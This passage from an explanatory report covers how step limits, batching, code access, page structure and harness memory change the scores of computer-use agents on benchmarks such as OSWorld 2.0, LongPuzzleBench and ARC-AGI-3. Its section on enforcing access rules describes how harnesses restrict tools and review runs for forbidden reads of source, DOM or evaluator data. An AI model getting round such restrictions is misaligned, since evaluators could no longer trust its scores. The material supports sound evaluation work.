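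OpenCUA-7B, a small open model that the lab ran three times at each limit, provides the table's best evidence that extra steps can lower scores. It averaged 28.2% at 50 steps and 26.6% at 100, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4 points. The difference is about four times its standard error, so repeating the runs on these tasks would probably show a drop again. However, singling out the clearest of the five drops exaggerates the evidence.

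### A lead that depends on the limit

Real agents can also switch order when the step limit changes, as in the invented two-agent example. At 15 steps, AutoGLM-OS-9B (Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI) beat CoACT-1 (Salesforce and two American universities) by 46.9% to 39.8%. At 50 steps, CoACT-1 won by 56.4% to 48.0%. Both agents could write code, and the table lists neither as using an accessibility tree.

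At 50 steps, CoACT-1 leads AutoGLM by 8.4 points, with an interval from about 1 to 16, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lead. At 15 steps, AutoGLM leads by 7.1 points, but the interval starts just below zero, so that lead could be due to chance. Raising the limit from 15 to 50 steps added 16.6 points to CoACT-1's score and 1.1 to AutoGLM's. The interval for this 15.5-point difference runs from about 5 to 26, so the extra steps clearly helped CoACT-1 more, even if AutoGLM's lead at 15 steps was partly luck.

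A better harness can improve an agent's score more than a higher step limit does. On its own, o3 reached 23.0% in 100 steps. Inside Agent S2.5, a harness from the company Simular, it reached 39.0% in 15 steps and 56.0% in 100. Xie and colleagues describe a common design for such systems, in which one model plans the work and another finds the right place on the screen. An agent that often misses the button needs more steps for the same task, so inaccurate clicking may explain part of the apparent need for a higher limit.

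These are all 2025 systems, and scores have since risen a lot. By August 2026 the best model without code or an accessibility tree was Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can write code, led the full table with 90.2%. Both had a 100-step limit. No 2026 model without code or an accessibility tree has scores at more than one step limit, so the table doesn't show whether newer models' scores would drop as much at 15 steps.

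### OSWorld 2.0 and its 500 steps

A limit of 100 steps would be far too low for the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld tasks. To file an expense claim in one of the new tasks, the agent has to read the company's rules, find receipts in email, match them to bank charges and revise the claim when a new message arrives partway through.

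Yuan and colleagues tested agents at limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, and their main results use 500. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which produce two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint. Partial credit is the average score per task when each checkpoint earns some of the points. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts full completion at 500 steps. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, gives both scores at all three limits in *OSWorld 2.0*.

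| Agent and tool calls | Full completion at 150 / 300 / 500 steps | Partial credit at 150 / 300 / 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0 / 13.0 / 13.0% | 46.7 / 49.5 / 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single | 4.6 / 13.0 / 13.9% | 20.3 / 39.8 / 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single | 4.6 / 6.5 / 8.3% | 20.0 / 35.8 / 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3, single | 1.9 / 3.7 / 4.6% | 8.2 / 16.6 / 22.3% |
| Kimi K2.6, single | 1.9 / 4.6 / 4.6% | 7.1 / 14.4 / 22.1% |

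With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 fully completed 14 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 5, a gap that just exceeds chance. With a limit of 500, they were level. Under the highest limit, GPT-5.5 used an average of 95 steps per task, while Opus 4.7 used 318. The 150-step limit therefore cut off many more of Opus 4.7's runs, and someone who saw only those results would have badly underrated it.

The effect of a higher limit also depends on which score is used. When the limit rose from 300 to 500 steps, Opus 4.7 gained 9.3 points of partial credit but completed only one more task, because it got further through many tasks without finishing them.

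Raising the step limit can also separate agents that scored about the same at a lower limit. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) includes the company's own figures for its agent Navigator n2. At 150 steps, Navigator n2 earned 45.5% partial credit, slightly less than GPT-5.5. At 300 steps it led GPT-5.5 by 62.0% to 49.5%, and at 500 it reached 65.2%. Both agents batched their tool calls, so batching alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 stopped improving.

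Even 500 steps may be too few for the longest tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but none of the agents plotted by Yuan and colleagues completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes. They conclude that agents lose track of information and accumulate errors over long tasks. This is plausible, but some runs probably also reached the step limit, since the agents averaged 301 to 450 steps on 42.9% of the tasks that take people over two hours. Repeating just those tasks with a 1,000-step limit would show how much of the failure was due to the cut-off.

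### How batching changes a limit

Yuan and colleagues ran two Claude models both with single tool calls and with a tool that batches several calls into one step, while GPT-5.5 always batches its calls.

| Model | Tool calls | Full completion | Partial credit | Calls per task | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 190.5 | 190.5 | $76.1 |
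| Claude Opus 4.8 | batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 481.8 | 103 | $72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318.4 | 318.4 | $35.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597.1 | 160.7 | $33.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 149.8 | 95.2 | $25.5 |

With batching, Opus 4.8 used about half as many steps but made two and a half times as many calls. It averaged 4.7 calls per step, so at that rate 500 steps would allow more than 2,300 calls, compared with 500 for the single-call version.

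The effect on scores is less certain. Full completion rose by 2.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 4.3 for Opus 4.7, or roughly two and five tasks out of 108, which could be chance. Partial credit rose by 5.5 points for Opus 4.8 and hardly changed for Opus 4.7. A limit of 150 steps would probably have produced a larger difference, because the average batched run of Opus 4.8 would have fitted within it but the average single-call run would not.

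Code has a similar effect, even without a batch tool, because one command can replace many clicks. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, compared with about 37% for Opus 4.7. This helps explain how GPT-5.5 earned as much partial credit as Opus 4.7 with fewer than half as many calls.

Step counts on the older benchmark have the same problem. GBOX Agent scored 64.2% on OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 15 steps, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored with a limit of 100. Yutori's table lists each agent's step limit but not how much it could do in one step, so it doesn't show whether GBOX Agent worked more efficiently or did more per step.

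Acting on an old screenshot is riskiest when things on the page move. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a moving pop-up covers a hotel booking page, and its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. This happens even with single calls, and a batch makes it worse because its later clicks rely on an even older screenshot.

A batch also takes longer to carry out because the harness pauses for three seconds after each action. If each call is one action, the pauses alone add up to about 24 minutes per task for batched Opus 4.8 and under 10 minutes for the single-call version, even though the batched version used fewer steps.

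The simplest way to compare models is to give them all the same batching rules. To compare complete systems that batch differently, evaluators need to publish the number of actions as well as the number of steps. The action count shows how much each agent did to the page, while the step count shows how often it looked at the result and could change its plan.

### The best OSWorld 2.0 scores since launch

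The best full-completion score at launch was 20.6%. Snorkel AI has since listed Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% full completion and 77.7% partial credit, using batched calls and 500 steps. It also lists scores of 31.4% and 68.3% for the same model and stated settings, without explaining the difference. The two runs may have used different versions of the tasks. Yuan and colleagues used a release from June 24 and warn that fixes to the tasks or websites can change scores, so results are comparable only within one release.

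Many of the newer scores don't meet that condition. Yutori lists Claude Fable 5.1 first in partial credit, at 77.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for the Fable 5.1 run, which also reached 41.7% full completion. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on only the offline part of the August 8 release, which has 82 of the 108 tasks according to *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents that improve by exploring. The 5.3-point gap therefore doesn't show which model is better, even though both scores appear under the 500-step heading.

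### Searching web apps for defects

OSWorld mixes desktop and web tasks, whereas *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested different step limits on agents that worked only in a browser. Its 20 web apps contain 95 inserted defects, such as a "Create" button that turns grey when someone types in the search box. The agent gets a running app and no specific task. It sees screenshots, acts by screen position and has to report anything that doesn't work. The main score is recall, the share of the 95 defects that the agent finds.

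Wang and colleagues let the agents take up to 500 actions, then calculated how many defects each had found at earlier stages of the same run. Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's harness Claude Code found 37.9% of the defects within 100 actions and 72.6% within 300. The next 200 actions added only 3.2 percentage points, or three defects. In a simpler harness, the same model found 42.1% within 300 actions and another 10.5 points by 500. The gap between the two harnesses narrowed from 30.5 points at 300 actions to about 23 at 500.

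This method gives results for every smaller limit from one long run. It suits bug hunting because a report filed at action 80 still counts at action 500. It also keeps random variation between runs from affecting the comparison between limits. But recall in a single run can only stay level or rise, so the experiment couldn't have detected harm from a higher limit. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, which may increase as the agent continues.

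More actions eventually stopped helping because displaying the relevant element was often not enough to find the defect. By 300 actions, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code had displayed the relevant element for 94.7% of the defects but had reported only 72.6% of them. Many defects appear only after a particular sequence of actions, which an agent may not try. No model in the simple harness found any of the greyed-out-button defects, mostly because the models never tried the button while a search was active.

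Agents also saw errors and failed to recognise them. In one app, a converter turned 421 into the Roman numeral CDXX, which is 420. The agent noted that the converter "works normally" and moved on. Another 200 actions would have helped only if the agent had returned to check the answer.

### Why extra steps help, stop helping or hurt

Extra steps help most when the limit is too short for the task. Yuan and colleagues put the average task on the original OSWorld at about 30 steps, so a limit of 15 stops many runs before they could reasonably finish. This fits the reruns, in which every model improved when the limit rose from 15 to 50 steps and few improved much beyond that.

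Extra steps also let an agent find and correct its mistakes, but Yuan and colleagues found that every agent on OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair combined. Most of the extra steps therefore went into continuing the task, which helps only if the work so far is right.

Raising the step limit stops helping an agent once it ends its runs before reaching the limit. GPT-5.5 submitted unfinished or incorrect work with hundreds of steps left, which is probably why it scored the same at 300 and 500 steps. Better checking before submission might help such an agent.

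Other agents use all the steps they get without making progress. They retry the same thing, reset, and switch between clicking and writing code. Yuan and colleagues call this churn and found the highest rate, 24%, in MiniMax M3, which scored zero on 45% of its tasks. Giving such agents more steps mainly makes these failures more expensive.

Extra steps could plausibly lower a score in two ways. An agent may complete the task, fail to notice and then undo part of its work. A lower limit could stop the agent while the result was still correct, and the run would pass if the verifier also checks runs that the harness cuts off. An agent may also forget details as its history grows. In the expense task, Claude Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence correctly but later submitted a claim with some wrong daily allowances and attachments. Either could explain OpenCUA-7B's lower score at 100 steps,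 but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which did. Checking the saved state after every step would reveal how often an agent reached the right result and then lost it.

### Choosing a limit

Wang and colleagues chose 300 actions for their main results because their strongest agent had almost stopped improving by then and longer runs cost more. Testing a few agents first is better than guessing, but the chosen limit then depends on which agents the evaluator tests. For example, the same model in the simpler harness was still finding defects at 300 actions. A safer rule is to raise the limit until every agent in the comparison has levelled off, or to publish results at several limits if that is too expensive.

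Evaluators can also set a different limit for each task, for example three times the number of steps in the shortest known solution. A single limit of 50 steps leaves plenty of room for error on a task that needs two clicks but little room on one that needs forty. But someone has to find a good solution to every task and count its steps the way the harness does. A limit based on a person's clicks would be far too generous for an agent that batches five actions into a step.

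Cost is a better guide for choosing an agent for actual work. On OSWorld 2.0, running Opus 4.7 with single calls through all 108 tasks cost about $1,030 at 150 steps, $2,470 at 300 and $3,870 at 500. It fully completed 5, 14 and 15 tasks respectively, or about $206, $176 and $258 per completed task, so 300 steps gave the best value. GPT-5.5 completed 14 tasks at every limit, and its cost per completed task rose from about $134 at 150 steps to $196 at 300, so the lowest limit would have been better value. Someone who can use partly finished work might still prefer 500 steps for Opus 4.7, since its partial credit kept rising.

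This cost is one argument for tight limits. For the price of one 500-step run of Opus 4.7, an evaluator could reduce the error in the score by paying for more than three 150-step runs or for many more tasks. Tight limits also penalise aimless clicking, and they suit uses in which someone is waiting for the answer, since most people would rather change a delivery address themselves than wait for an agent to take 300 steps.

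Generous limits are better for finding out what an agent can do. Results depend less on how the harness counts steps, and fewer runs end with an unknown outcome. Generous limits are also more likely to remain usable as agents take on longer tasks. In two comparisons, a higher limit changed the conclusion. A 15-step test would have ranked AutoGLM-OS-9B above CoACT-1, and a 150-step test would have made Opus 4.7 look much weaker than GPT-5.5.

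For most comparisons, a high step limit with a full log is the better choice, because an evaluator can use a long run to estimate the results at lower limits but can't tell from a short run what the agent would have done with more steps. To make these estimates, the evaluator must save a copy of the result at each lower limit, since the final state doesn't show what the agent had achieved by step 50, for example. Agents may behave differently under a lower limit, so evaluators should also run a small sample of tasks with that limit enforced, and tell the agent about it in the same way as in the long runs. If the two sets of results agree, the long runs can replace separate tests at 15, 50 and 100 steps.

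## Experiments that change what the agent may see or run

How much an agent can do within a step limit depends partly on what it may see or run. An agent that receives a page's text doesn't have to scroll to read it, and one that can run a program may work out and play twenty moves in a game in a single step. To measure how much this access helps, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with different levels of access.

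### Levels of access

A harness can supply anything from a picture of the page to the grader's own records. The table starts with the narrowest access.

| What the agent can use | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Screenshots, with clicks and typing by screen position |
| Page address and tabs | The current web address and the list of open pages |
| Labelled elements or accessibility tree | The role, name and often a number for each button, link or field |
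| Full DOM | The browser's whole tree of the page, including text that the page doesn't display |
| Page variables and code run inside the page | Values held by the page's own scripts, and the power to change the page without clicking |
| Source files and network traffic | The site's program code and the data it exchanges with its server |
| The verifier's data | Correct answers, or the signals that decide whether an episode succeeded |

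Access to page structure affects when an agent learns something, as well as what it learns. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to tell web agents apart, gives the example of a button below the visible part of a page. An agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll and look again before it can choose the button, while one that reads the DOM or the accessibility tree may consider it immediately. On a long page, reading the structure could save several steps.

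Reading and acting are separate permissions. To generate training data, Pham-Dinh and colleagues let a model read the DOM and write scripts, but the scripts could act only through mouse and keyboard events on visible elements. The recordings contain screenshots and actions at screen positions, but not what the model had read.

It also matters where code runs, since "code execution" can mean using a program to process screenshots the agent has already received or running a program inside the page. The first adds calculation but no new information about the page, while the second can read the DOM and the page's variables.

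A rule that lets an agent see "what a user or script can observe" combines two different limits. A user sees the displayed page, but an ordinary script can read the whole DOM, including hidden text. Even "a user" is vague, because anyone can open the browser's developer tools and read the page's source. Listing the sources the agent may read and the inputs it may send is clearer.

### The same puzzles with and without code

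*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general-purpose models on the same browser puzzles under two access rules. Its 114 levels come from six games and are grouped into 16 objectives. Each objective is one game at one difficulty, and most contain three to ten levels that the agent must solve in order. The agent has 3,600 seconds per objective, including the model's thinking time, and no limit on actions. It starts from a home screen, is not given the rules, and has to find the game, solve the levels and restart when it gets stuck. One human player solved all 16 objectives under the same conditions, with a median of 204 clicks, drags or swipes per objective and 2,500 on the longest.

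In the Native GUI Actions setting, the model sees screenshots, clicks and drags at screen positions, and presses keys. In Code Execution CUA (for "computer-use agent"), it may also write and run programs that process the screenshots, but it can still change the game only through the pointer or keyboard. The models ran in OpenAI's Codex harness in both settings. The main score is the share of objectives on which an agent solves every level, averaged within each game and then across the six games.

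| Model | Native actions only | With code | Native steps when code was available | Cost of all 16 objectives, native / with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | $129.70 / $73.58 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.8% | 80.0% | 41.1% | $58.41 / $19.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.1% | 88.3% | 8.5% | $161.87 / $63.51 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.7% | 70.6% | 59.3% | $96.91 / $68.74 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 53.9% | 76.1% | 17.5% | $5.56 / $3.64 |
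| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 67.2% | 11.7% | $14.85 / $10.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 48.3% | 45.0% | 33.1% | $56.32 / $37.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.0% | 39.4% | 52.5% | $5.97 / $2.57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33.9% | 36.1% | 65.4% | $3.53 / $3.30 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 33.9% | 39.4% | 51.0% | $16.94 / $14.90 |

Code raised six scores, lowered three and left GPT-6 Astra's unchanged. It also reduced every model's cost at list prices, cutting the total for the ten from about $550 to $297.

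The individual gains are less certain than they look, because each model attempted each objective only once per setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 71.1% to 88.3% comes from solving 14 objectives instead of 11. Across all ten models, only the run with code solved the objective in 15 of the 160 pairs of runs, and only the native run did in 7. If code made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time. Counting levels gives stronger evidence. The run with code solved more levels in 38 pairs and fewer in 17, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time by chance. That figure somewhat overstates the certainty, because all ten models played the same puzzles.

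GPT-6 Astra solved every objective but one both with and without code, so code could have added only one more. The identical scores therefore don't show that code was useless to it. With code it solved 24.9 levels an hour instead of 15.1, but finishing sooner earned no extra credit.

The objective it missed was the hard version of Bolt Unscrew, in which the player moves screws between holes to release boards. Moving a screw without releasing a board uses up a free hole, and the level is lost once no hole is free, although the game doesn't indicate this. The human solved all eight levels, while no agent solved more than four in either setting.

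### Why code helped

Code helped mainly by saving time. Zhang and colleagues compared levels that a model had solved both with access to code and in the native setting. With access to code, the model took a median of 60% of its native time on levels where it used code for computation, and 94% on levels where it only clicked and looked. The faster interface therefore explains little of the gain.

A typical program copied the board from a screenshot, searched for a solution and replayed the moves in one call. On the hard levels of Maze Paint, where the player paints every cell of a maze by sliding through it, GPT-5.6 Sol needed 47 to 84 calls per level with native actions and ran out of time on the tenth. With code, it needed three or four calls for most levels and finished all ten in under 18 minutes.

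How much code helps therefore depends partly on the time limit. Native runs reached the deadline 41 times, and runs with code completed 11 of those objectives. In ten of the 11, the native agent had solved its last level within about 13 minutes of the deadline, so it was probably still making progress. A two-hour limit might have let some of these runs finish, which would have narrowed the gap between the two settings.

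Agents also gave up at different rates. GPT-6 Luna solved 28 more levels with code than in its native runs, although only 3.3% of its calls computed anything. The native runs had stopped earlier. GPT-5.6 Luna quit 11 of its 16 runs with code and solved 12 fewer levels that way. The two settings also connect the model to the browser through different tools, and Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat the gap as a difference between two whole systems rather than the effect of code alone.

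The native GUI action ratio, published alongside each score with code, is the share of steps that only look at the screen or send plain pointer and keyboard input. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.3% with a ratio of 8.5%, which shows that its score came mostly from something other than looking and clicking. But the ratio is a poor guide to how much code helped. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash both gained about 13 to 14 points, though their ratios were 59.3% and 11.7%. One reason is that a single step can send many inputs. Calls that computed something made up 20.1% of all calls in the code setting but sent 56.3% of the inputs to the games. The ratio also counts waiting and announcing the final answer as non-native, so a low ratio doesn't always mean heavy use of code. The share of inputs generated by a program would be a useful second figure.

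### Telling the agent what the evaluator knows

The evaluator detects when a Bolt Unscrew board is lost, but the agents can't see that result. To test how much this information would help, Zhang and colleagues restored 24 lost boards and had GPT-5.6 Sol continue from each for up to 300 seconds, once without help and once with a message that normal play could no longer complete the puzzle.

Without the message, the agent got back to a playable board in 8 of the 24 runs. In two-thirds of the runs, it treated rejected moves as missed clicks or tried other targets. With the message, it got back to a playable board in 23 runs, but it didn't finish the level in any of them and often created another dead end.

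Giving the agent a card with each game's rules had a similarly limited effect. The share of rules that GPT-5.6 Sol could state correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but level completion rose only from 50% to 60%. Extra information can therefore change what an agent does without changing its score much. However, these puzzles are hard even for an agent that knows the rules. The same kind of help could determine whether an agent succeeds on a task whose only difficulty is finding a fact.

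### Enforcing an access rule

An instruction not to read the page's code is weak protection if the agent has a tool that can read it. In the native setting of LongPuzzleBench, the harness removes that ability by giving the agent a single tool, which accepts a list of pointer and keyboard actions and returns a screenshot. The tool doesn't accept code, element names, file paths or questions about the page's state. The agent can press only letters and the keys needed for play, such as Enter and the arrows, so it can't use browser shortcuts or developer tools. It also can't navigate to another address.

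A separate program checks every call against the permitted format and the run's web address. If the agent uses another tool or sends a malformed call, the program stops the run and declares it invalid. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 34 browser games, uses a milder check that rejects only the forbidden or unreadable action. Such actions made up 0.8% of the total on average but 8.3% for one model, GLM-4.6V, and most of that model's were failures to produce a usable tool call rather than attempts to do something forbidden. A strict check can therefore void a run over a single formatting error, so evaluators should publish how many runs they voided and whether they replaced them, since a replacement gives the agent another try.

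Limits on an agent that can run code are harder to enforce because a programming environment connected to a browser has many possible uses, so the code setting of LongPuzzleBench relies more on written rules and later review. The instructions forbid the agent to read the game's source, the DOM, accessibility data, page variables or the evaluator's output, or to look up the games elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues then checked every scored run for access to source files or answers and found none.

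That check leaves one case unresolved. Zhang and colleagues report that agents used code to query the page's geometry, among other things. A script normally gets an element's size and position from the DOM, which the rules forbid agents to access. Knowing where the board is on the screen probably helps little with the puzzle, but it could make clicks more accurate. A review therefore has to look for the use of any forbidden source, not only for answers.

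Zhang and colleagues allow the agent to run programs on screenshots, which they call "permitted computation, not privileged access", because this gives it no hidden information. The programs work on images the agent has already received, and they can change the game only through ordinary inputs. The distinction is sound, since a person could also copy a board onto paper or into a program and look for a solution there. But the resulting score no longer measures only how well the model reasons about what it sees. Zhang and colleagues use the native results to measure that.

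### Office work with and without a browser

LongPuzzleBench kept the browser in both settings, but Artificial Analysis removed it in one version of the 52 office tasks. The strongest agents complete 98% of these tasks from screenshots. In the version without a browser, the model gets the same instructions, the files themselves and three tools: one to run code, one to display an image and one to end the task.

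The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way, and each attempt cost between a third and half as much. The cost per attempt fell from $0.17 to $0.087 for GPT-6.1 Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Claude Opus 5.5. Code saved more on 25 longer banking tasks, which give the model a median of ten source files. On those tasks, it cost about 80% less than the browser for Terra and about 90% less for GPT-6 Luna.

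A two-point gain on 52 tasks is about one task's worth of credit. Two tasks that involve following a drawn line accounted for all the points Opus 5.5 lost in the browser and more than 80% of those Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol lost. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and Terra 99.6% from screenshots, which leaves almost nothing for code to improve.

Models that work from pixels still have difficulty reading the screen. Misreading it caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. Terra, Opus 5.5, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. A model with access to the file can read a cell's exact value, so better reading probably explains some of the advantage of code.

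The comparison changed several things together, because the code runs could access files directly as well as compute. Some instructions also name actions in the Office interface, such as cutting with Ctrl+X, and Artificial Analysis left these unchanged for agents without that interface. The results show that someone who has the files and wants the work done is usually better off letting the agent use code. They don't show what a DOM or an accessibility tree would add to a browser agent.

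### Screenshots against page structure

A list of page elements can greatly help agents that click inaccurately. *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a paper on shortening the accessibility tree, reports success rates of 7.0% with screenshots and 15.6% with the tree written out as a list, across ten categories of desktop tasks. In Chrome, the rates were 4.5% and 18.2%. Those scores are very low by late-2026 standards, and the gap may be due more to weak clicking than to the use of screenshots.

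One of its examples, in which a privacy notice covers a flight booking page, shows how each view can fail. The agent with screenshots recognised the notice but clicked in the wrong place. The other agent had the tree, which lists what is on a page but may not show what is in front. It could name its targets exactly, but it didn't realise that the notice was blocking the page and tried to use the controls behind it.

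*HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare administration, also found that agents generally succeeded more often with accessibility trees than with screenshots. The advantage was greatest when the agents also received written guidance on using each portal. The paper nevertheless uses screenshots for its main results, and notes that structured page data is often unavailable where such agents would work.

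Stronger models show a less consistent pattern. *EngiWorld* tested three models on the same 100 on-screen engineering tasks, with screenshots alone and with an accessibility tree added. The tree raised Kimi K3's score and lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's. It also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 29.8 to 29.1, but a change that small on 100 tasks could easily be chance. All three models did best with full-resolution screenshots, so an evaluator who shrinks the images to save money also restricts what the agent can see.

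More page data doesn't always help either. *Read More, Think More* (2026) used WorkArena, a set of business-software tasks, to compare accessibility trees with HTML, the markup from which a browser builds the DOM. Stronger models and models with more room to reason made better use of HTML. Within a model family, smaller models tended to lose more from switching from accessibility trees to HTML. HTML helped with filtering and sorting lists and reading charts, but hurt performance on filling in forms, searching a knowledge base and ordering services. Which input scores better could therefore depend on whether a benchmark has more forms or more charts.

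HTML is also very long. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists WorkArena pages of 40,000 to 500,000 tokens and raw DOMs of up to 800,000. The accessibility tree is much shorter. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single field for a parcel's weight took more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree.

Most harnesses therefore shorten the text before passing it to the model. One method in the survey reduces a page of more than 500 elements to fewer than 20. Such filtering could remove an element the task needs, but rule-based pruning seems to do little harm. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) tested it on WebArena with Gemini 3 Flash and found only a small effect on success. Pruning mainly saved tokens, which largely offset the tokens added by raising the step limit from 10 to 15. The extra steps produced most of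 the improvement in success. When money is limited, cutting redundant page text to pay for more steps seems worthwhile.

Access also covers how an agent acts. Ouyang and colleagues had models play the same games from screenshots under two control schemes. A model either sent raw mouse and keyboard input or chose from named actions such as "jump" and "move left", which the harness translated into key presses. They ran two versions of Qwen3-VL ten times under each scheme.

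| Model | Raw mouse and keyboard | Named game actions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.7% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 13.8% | 13.6% |

The average success rates differ by 0.2 points for both models. With ten full runs each, a difference of just over one point would have stood out from the variation between runs, so named actions gave these models no substantial advantage or disadvantage. But both models failed most of the tasks either way, and an easier way to press keys can't help much if the agent doesn't know which key to press.

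Published rankings sometimes mix these differences together. *Best model for browser agents* (2026), from Browser Use, a company that sells its own model, scored every model on the same 180 live-website tasks with the same judge. But it ran the large labs' models in one harness, BrowserCode, and the company's own model in another. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 81.3 at $1.92 a task, and the company's model scored 72.9 at 11 cents. The ranking may help someone choose between those complete products, but it doesn't show how the models would compare in the same harness.

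### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

A harness can also change a score by controlling what the agent remembers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the agent must work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives results for one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

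| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

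The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both harnesses use maximum effort. The effort setting also appears to matter far more under the Standard harness than under the Provider Adapter. This may be because a model that has to reconstruct its understanding from notes must think harder each time than one that keeps its reasoning. In games solved under both harnesses, the model used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter.

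OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's own. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra are in the same direction. Neither comparison shows how much each of the two changes contributed.

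Both harnesses have a reasonable purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through a single interface, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. OpenAI argues that the Provider Adapter matches how people use its models. A score from either should be reported with the harness's name. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the age of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize, which produced the figure, says that it isn't claiming GPT-6 Astra has reached artificial general intelligence.

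A browser benchmark's harness also determines how many old screenshots and how much earlier reasoning an agent keeps. Two agents limited to pixels may therefore still differ in what they can remember, so a full description of their access has to cover memory too.

### Choosing between pixels and structured access

The best reason to restrict agents to pixels is that screenshots work almost everywhere. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers several operating systems, uses only screenshots in its main tests because they are available on every platform, whereas accessibility data can be incomplete or missing. *Building Browser Agents* notes that many live websites also don't label their elements fully. An agent that depends on labels may fail on such a site even though a person would find it easy to use.

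Restricting agents to screenshots and ordinary input also keeps the test close to what a person sees. It removes most of the risk that privileged access will give away an answer, and the evaluator doesn't have to inspect every page for hidden text.

The strongest models now click accurately enough for such a test to be informative, at least on ordinary office software, where several lost no points to clicking errors. Inaccurate clicking used to be the usual objection to such tests, and it is still a problem for small models. A developer of a small model may reasonably want to test its planning separately from its clicking accuracy. Numbered elements allow this if every agent in the comparison gets them.

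Lower cost is a strong reason to give an agent code and files, but a weaker reason to give it page structure. Code made agents cheaper to run in both LongPuzzleBench and the office study, whereas an accessibility tree can make them slower and more expensive. *OSWorld-Human* found that the harness needs time to build the tree, especially for programs with many elements, and that the tree can add thousands of tokens to every prompt. *WARC-Bench* (2025), which tests short tasks on archived web pages, reports that its screenshot-only agent performed well while using far fewer tokens and steps than other computer-use agents. Those agents differed in other ways too, but the result shows that an agent can work from screenshots without using many tokens or steps.

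Another argument for wider access is that some agents have it in real use. If a company gives an agent its files and a programming environment, a score earned without them is no use to it. The argument is especially strong for accessibility trees because people who use screen readers rely on the same information, so it would be odd to treat all of it as a hidden shortcut. An agent that uses the tree can also reveal where a site would fail those people. An evaluator who allows the tree can still remove elements that neither sighted nor screen-reader users could reach.

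Pixels with native input are the best default for comparing how well models operate web pages. The rule is easy to state, the harness can enforce it, and it applies to pages with or without good labels. Evaluators choosing a system to deploy should allow whatever the deployment will allow. Running the same tasks under both conditions, as Zhang and colleagues did, costs more but shows how much of a score depends on the extra access. Their cheapest model cost less than seven dollars for all 32 runs, so the expense is hardly an obstacle for small models.

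## Studies that time agents and people

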